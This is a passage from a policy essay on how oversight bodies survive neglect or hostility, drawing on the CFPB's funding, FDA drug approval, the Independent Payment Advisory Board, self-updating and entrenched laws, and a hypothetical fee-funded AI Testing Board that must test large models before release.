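A separate source of money protects an agency when lawmakers fail to pass a budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But the bureau's head has to request the money. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed none for the next quarter. Later that year Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by almost half.

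Congress can also make a power depend on the body that oversees it, as it did in drug law. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer there, kept thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s by repeatedly asking for more information. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for approval, so a slow or understaffed agency now delays new drugs instead of letting them through.

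Such a rule for surveillance could stop the government from renewing its Section 702 certifications while the privacy board lacks a quorum. A president who valued the surveillance would then have a strong reason to keep the board's seats filled. The drawback is that a few senators could end the programme by blocking nominees, even if most of Congress wanted both the programme and the board. This kind of rule has a drawback for medicines too, because delay can cause deaths.

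### The board that never met

The Independent Payment Advisory Board had a stronger default than any of the oversight bodies described so far, but it never acted. Congress created it in 2010, as part of the Affordable Care Act, to limit Medicare spending. If officials projected that spending would grow faster than a target, the board's fifteen members would propose savings. Their proposals would take effect unless Congress passed an alternative that saved as much. If the board proposed nothing, the health secretary would have to write a proposal.

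No president ever appointed anyone to the Independent Payment Advisory Board. Medicare spending also grew slowly enough that no savings proposal was ever required, so the secretary of health and human services never had to write one in the board's place. Opponents in both parties disliked giving so much power to an unelected board. The Affordable Care Act had tried to protect the board by creating a special procedure for abolishing it, which was available only briefly in 2017 and required a three-fifths vote in each chamber. In February 2018 Congress abolished the board through an ordinary budget law, which passed the Senate by 71 votes to 28.

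Spending stayed below the trigger, so it is unknown whether the board's proposals would have survived. Its history does show that a reversed vote is useless until someone makes a proposal. The base closure commissions avoided this problem because the defense secretary wanted closures and supplied a list. Nobody in office had a similar reason to propose Medicare cuts before the law required them.

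### Laws that update themselves

A permanent law can stay in force while circumstances weaken it, as happened to the minimum wage in the 1980s. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) recommends laws that adjust automatically, using a measure chosen in advance, so that Congress doesn't have to vote on each change. American income tax brackets already rise with inflation, and some unemployment benefits depend on a state's unemployment rate.

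Kysar contrasts self-updating laws with laws that threaten Congress with a bad outcome if it doesn't act. In 1985 Congress set yearly targets for reducing the budget deficit, with automatic spending cuts if it missed them. Legislators used accounting tricks and moved the targets, then replaced the system in 1990. A self-updating law doesn't rely on such a threat, though Congress can still change the formula if it dislikes the result.

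The main difficulty, as Kysar acknowledges, is finding a good measure in advance. For AI, two reasonable measures would move a legal threshold in opposite directions. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If the threshold followed the size of the largest models, it would rise, and the law would stop covering last year's models even if they were still dangerous. If it followed improvements in training methods, which let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, it would fall and cover more and more small companies. Legislators would have to decide whether to regulate the most advanced models or every model above a fixed level of ability, and an automatic formula would keep that choice in effect for years.

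Company safety frameworks have a different weakness. Outsiders may not notice what a revision changed. Zhu proposes a legal duty to list every change, which neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes. Zhu also found nine cases in which a company had changed a document without giving it a new version number or web address. A useful duty would therefore also require companies to keep the old texts online, which would take very little effort. Companies could still weaken their promises, but outsiders would no longer have to search for the changes.

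### May one legislature bind the next?

A safeguard that survives neglect can also remain in force after it has lost support. Adler and Walker (2020), in *Delegation and Time*, argue that agencies use powers from old laws in ways that the enacting Congress never considered and the current Congress might reject. They want Congress to reauthorise regulatory laws regularly, sometimes with sunset clauses to force a vote, though they accept that in some fields the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

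Entrenchment goes further than permanence by restricting how later legislatures can repeal a law, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote. American lawyers generally believe that an ordinary statute can't impose such a restriction. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged that view in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), arguing that the Constitution doesn't forbid entrenchment and that legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, such as by borrowing money or signing long contracts. They also thought entrenchment could be useful, because people will make investments that depend on a policy only if they expect it to last.

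John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that the Constitution gives each Congress the full power to legislate, which an earlier Congress can't take away. In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, published the same year, John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport objected to letting a bare majority pass a law that only a larger majority can repeal. They argued that a rule should be hard to repeal only if it was equally hard to pass, as constitutional amendments are. The comparison with debt also has limits, since a later Congress can pay off a loan, but an entrenched law is meant to stop it from changing course.

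The arguments against entrenching rules are more convincing for AI, because nobody yet knows which rules will work, and a majority that opposed oversight could just as easily entrench a ban on it.

A later Congress can repeal most of the devices described here with an ordinary law, so they don't depend on Posner and Vermeule being right. Reversed votes come closest to entrenchment. A base closure list needed no vote in Congress to take effect, but stopping it would probably have taken two-thirds of both chambers. Because the closure authority expired, each grant of it covered a limited number of lists, which made that imbalance easier to accept. The Medicare board had no end date, which may be one reason it attracted so much opposition.

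### An AI testing body under pressure

Suppose Congress passed a permanent law creating an AI Testing Board with these features:

- Five members serve six-year terms, with one term ending every 14 months or so. Members stay until somebody replaces them, and three make a quorum.
- Large developers pay a total of $60 million a year in fees. The statute sets the amount, the Treasury collects it, and the board can spend it without an appropriation. The board also keeps a $30 million reserve.
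- A developer can't release a large new model until the board has tested it and published a report. If no report appears within 90 days, an outside auditor from a list approved earlier can do the testing and publish the results.
- Career staff can test models and publish reports without a vote of the members, an arrangement similar to the privacy board's rules for working without a quorum.
- The board reviews its definition of a large model every two years and can change it. If it does nothing, the old definition stays.

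After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, a hostile president could probably fire all five members in one day. Their right to stay until replaced would not help, but the staff could continue testing. If the president also ordered the staff to stop, the release rule would still hold. Developers would have to wait 90 days and then pay an auditor, which would give them a reason to ask the president to restore the board. The rule is inflexible, because a harmless or useful model would face the same delay. The auditors would also be a weaker check than the board, since developers would choose and pay them.

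A cleverer president would fill the seats with people who approved a one-page report on every model. That would satisfy the release rule, and none of the defaults would help, because they all take effect only when someone fails to act. The statute could require certain tests and let outsiders sue if the board skipped them. But detailed requirements go out of date quickly, and a model could be released before a court ruled.

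Now suppose the president is friendly to the board but Congress is deadlocked and the Senate confirms nobody. If members had to leave when their terms ended, a full board would lose its quorum after about three years and seven months. Because they can stay, the board keeps all five members unless some resign or die. It can also update its definition of a large model without waiting for Congress. But members chosen years earlier would then be making new rules for technology that Congress hadn't considered, which is what worries Adler and Walker.

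If Congress passes no appropriation by 1 October, the board can keep paying its staff from fees. If one of six equal contributors stopped paying, the board would lose $10 million a year, and the reserve would cover the gap for three years. Fixing the fee in the statute also prevents a hostile chair from repeating Vought's decision not to ask for money. But with 3% inflation, $60 million in fees would in ten years buy only what about $45 million buys today, so the fee should rise automatically with prices. With fee funding, Congress would lose its yearly chance to question the board's spending, and the board would depend on money from the companies it tests.

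The fee could also become the easiest part of the law to attack. Repealing the board would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, but a fee is a budget matter, so a simple majority could probably cut it to zero in a reconciliation bill. Congress used such a bill in 2025 to reduce the consumer bureau's funding. The board would still have its statute and its members, but only enough money for six months.
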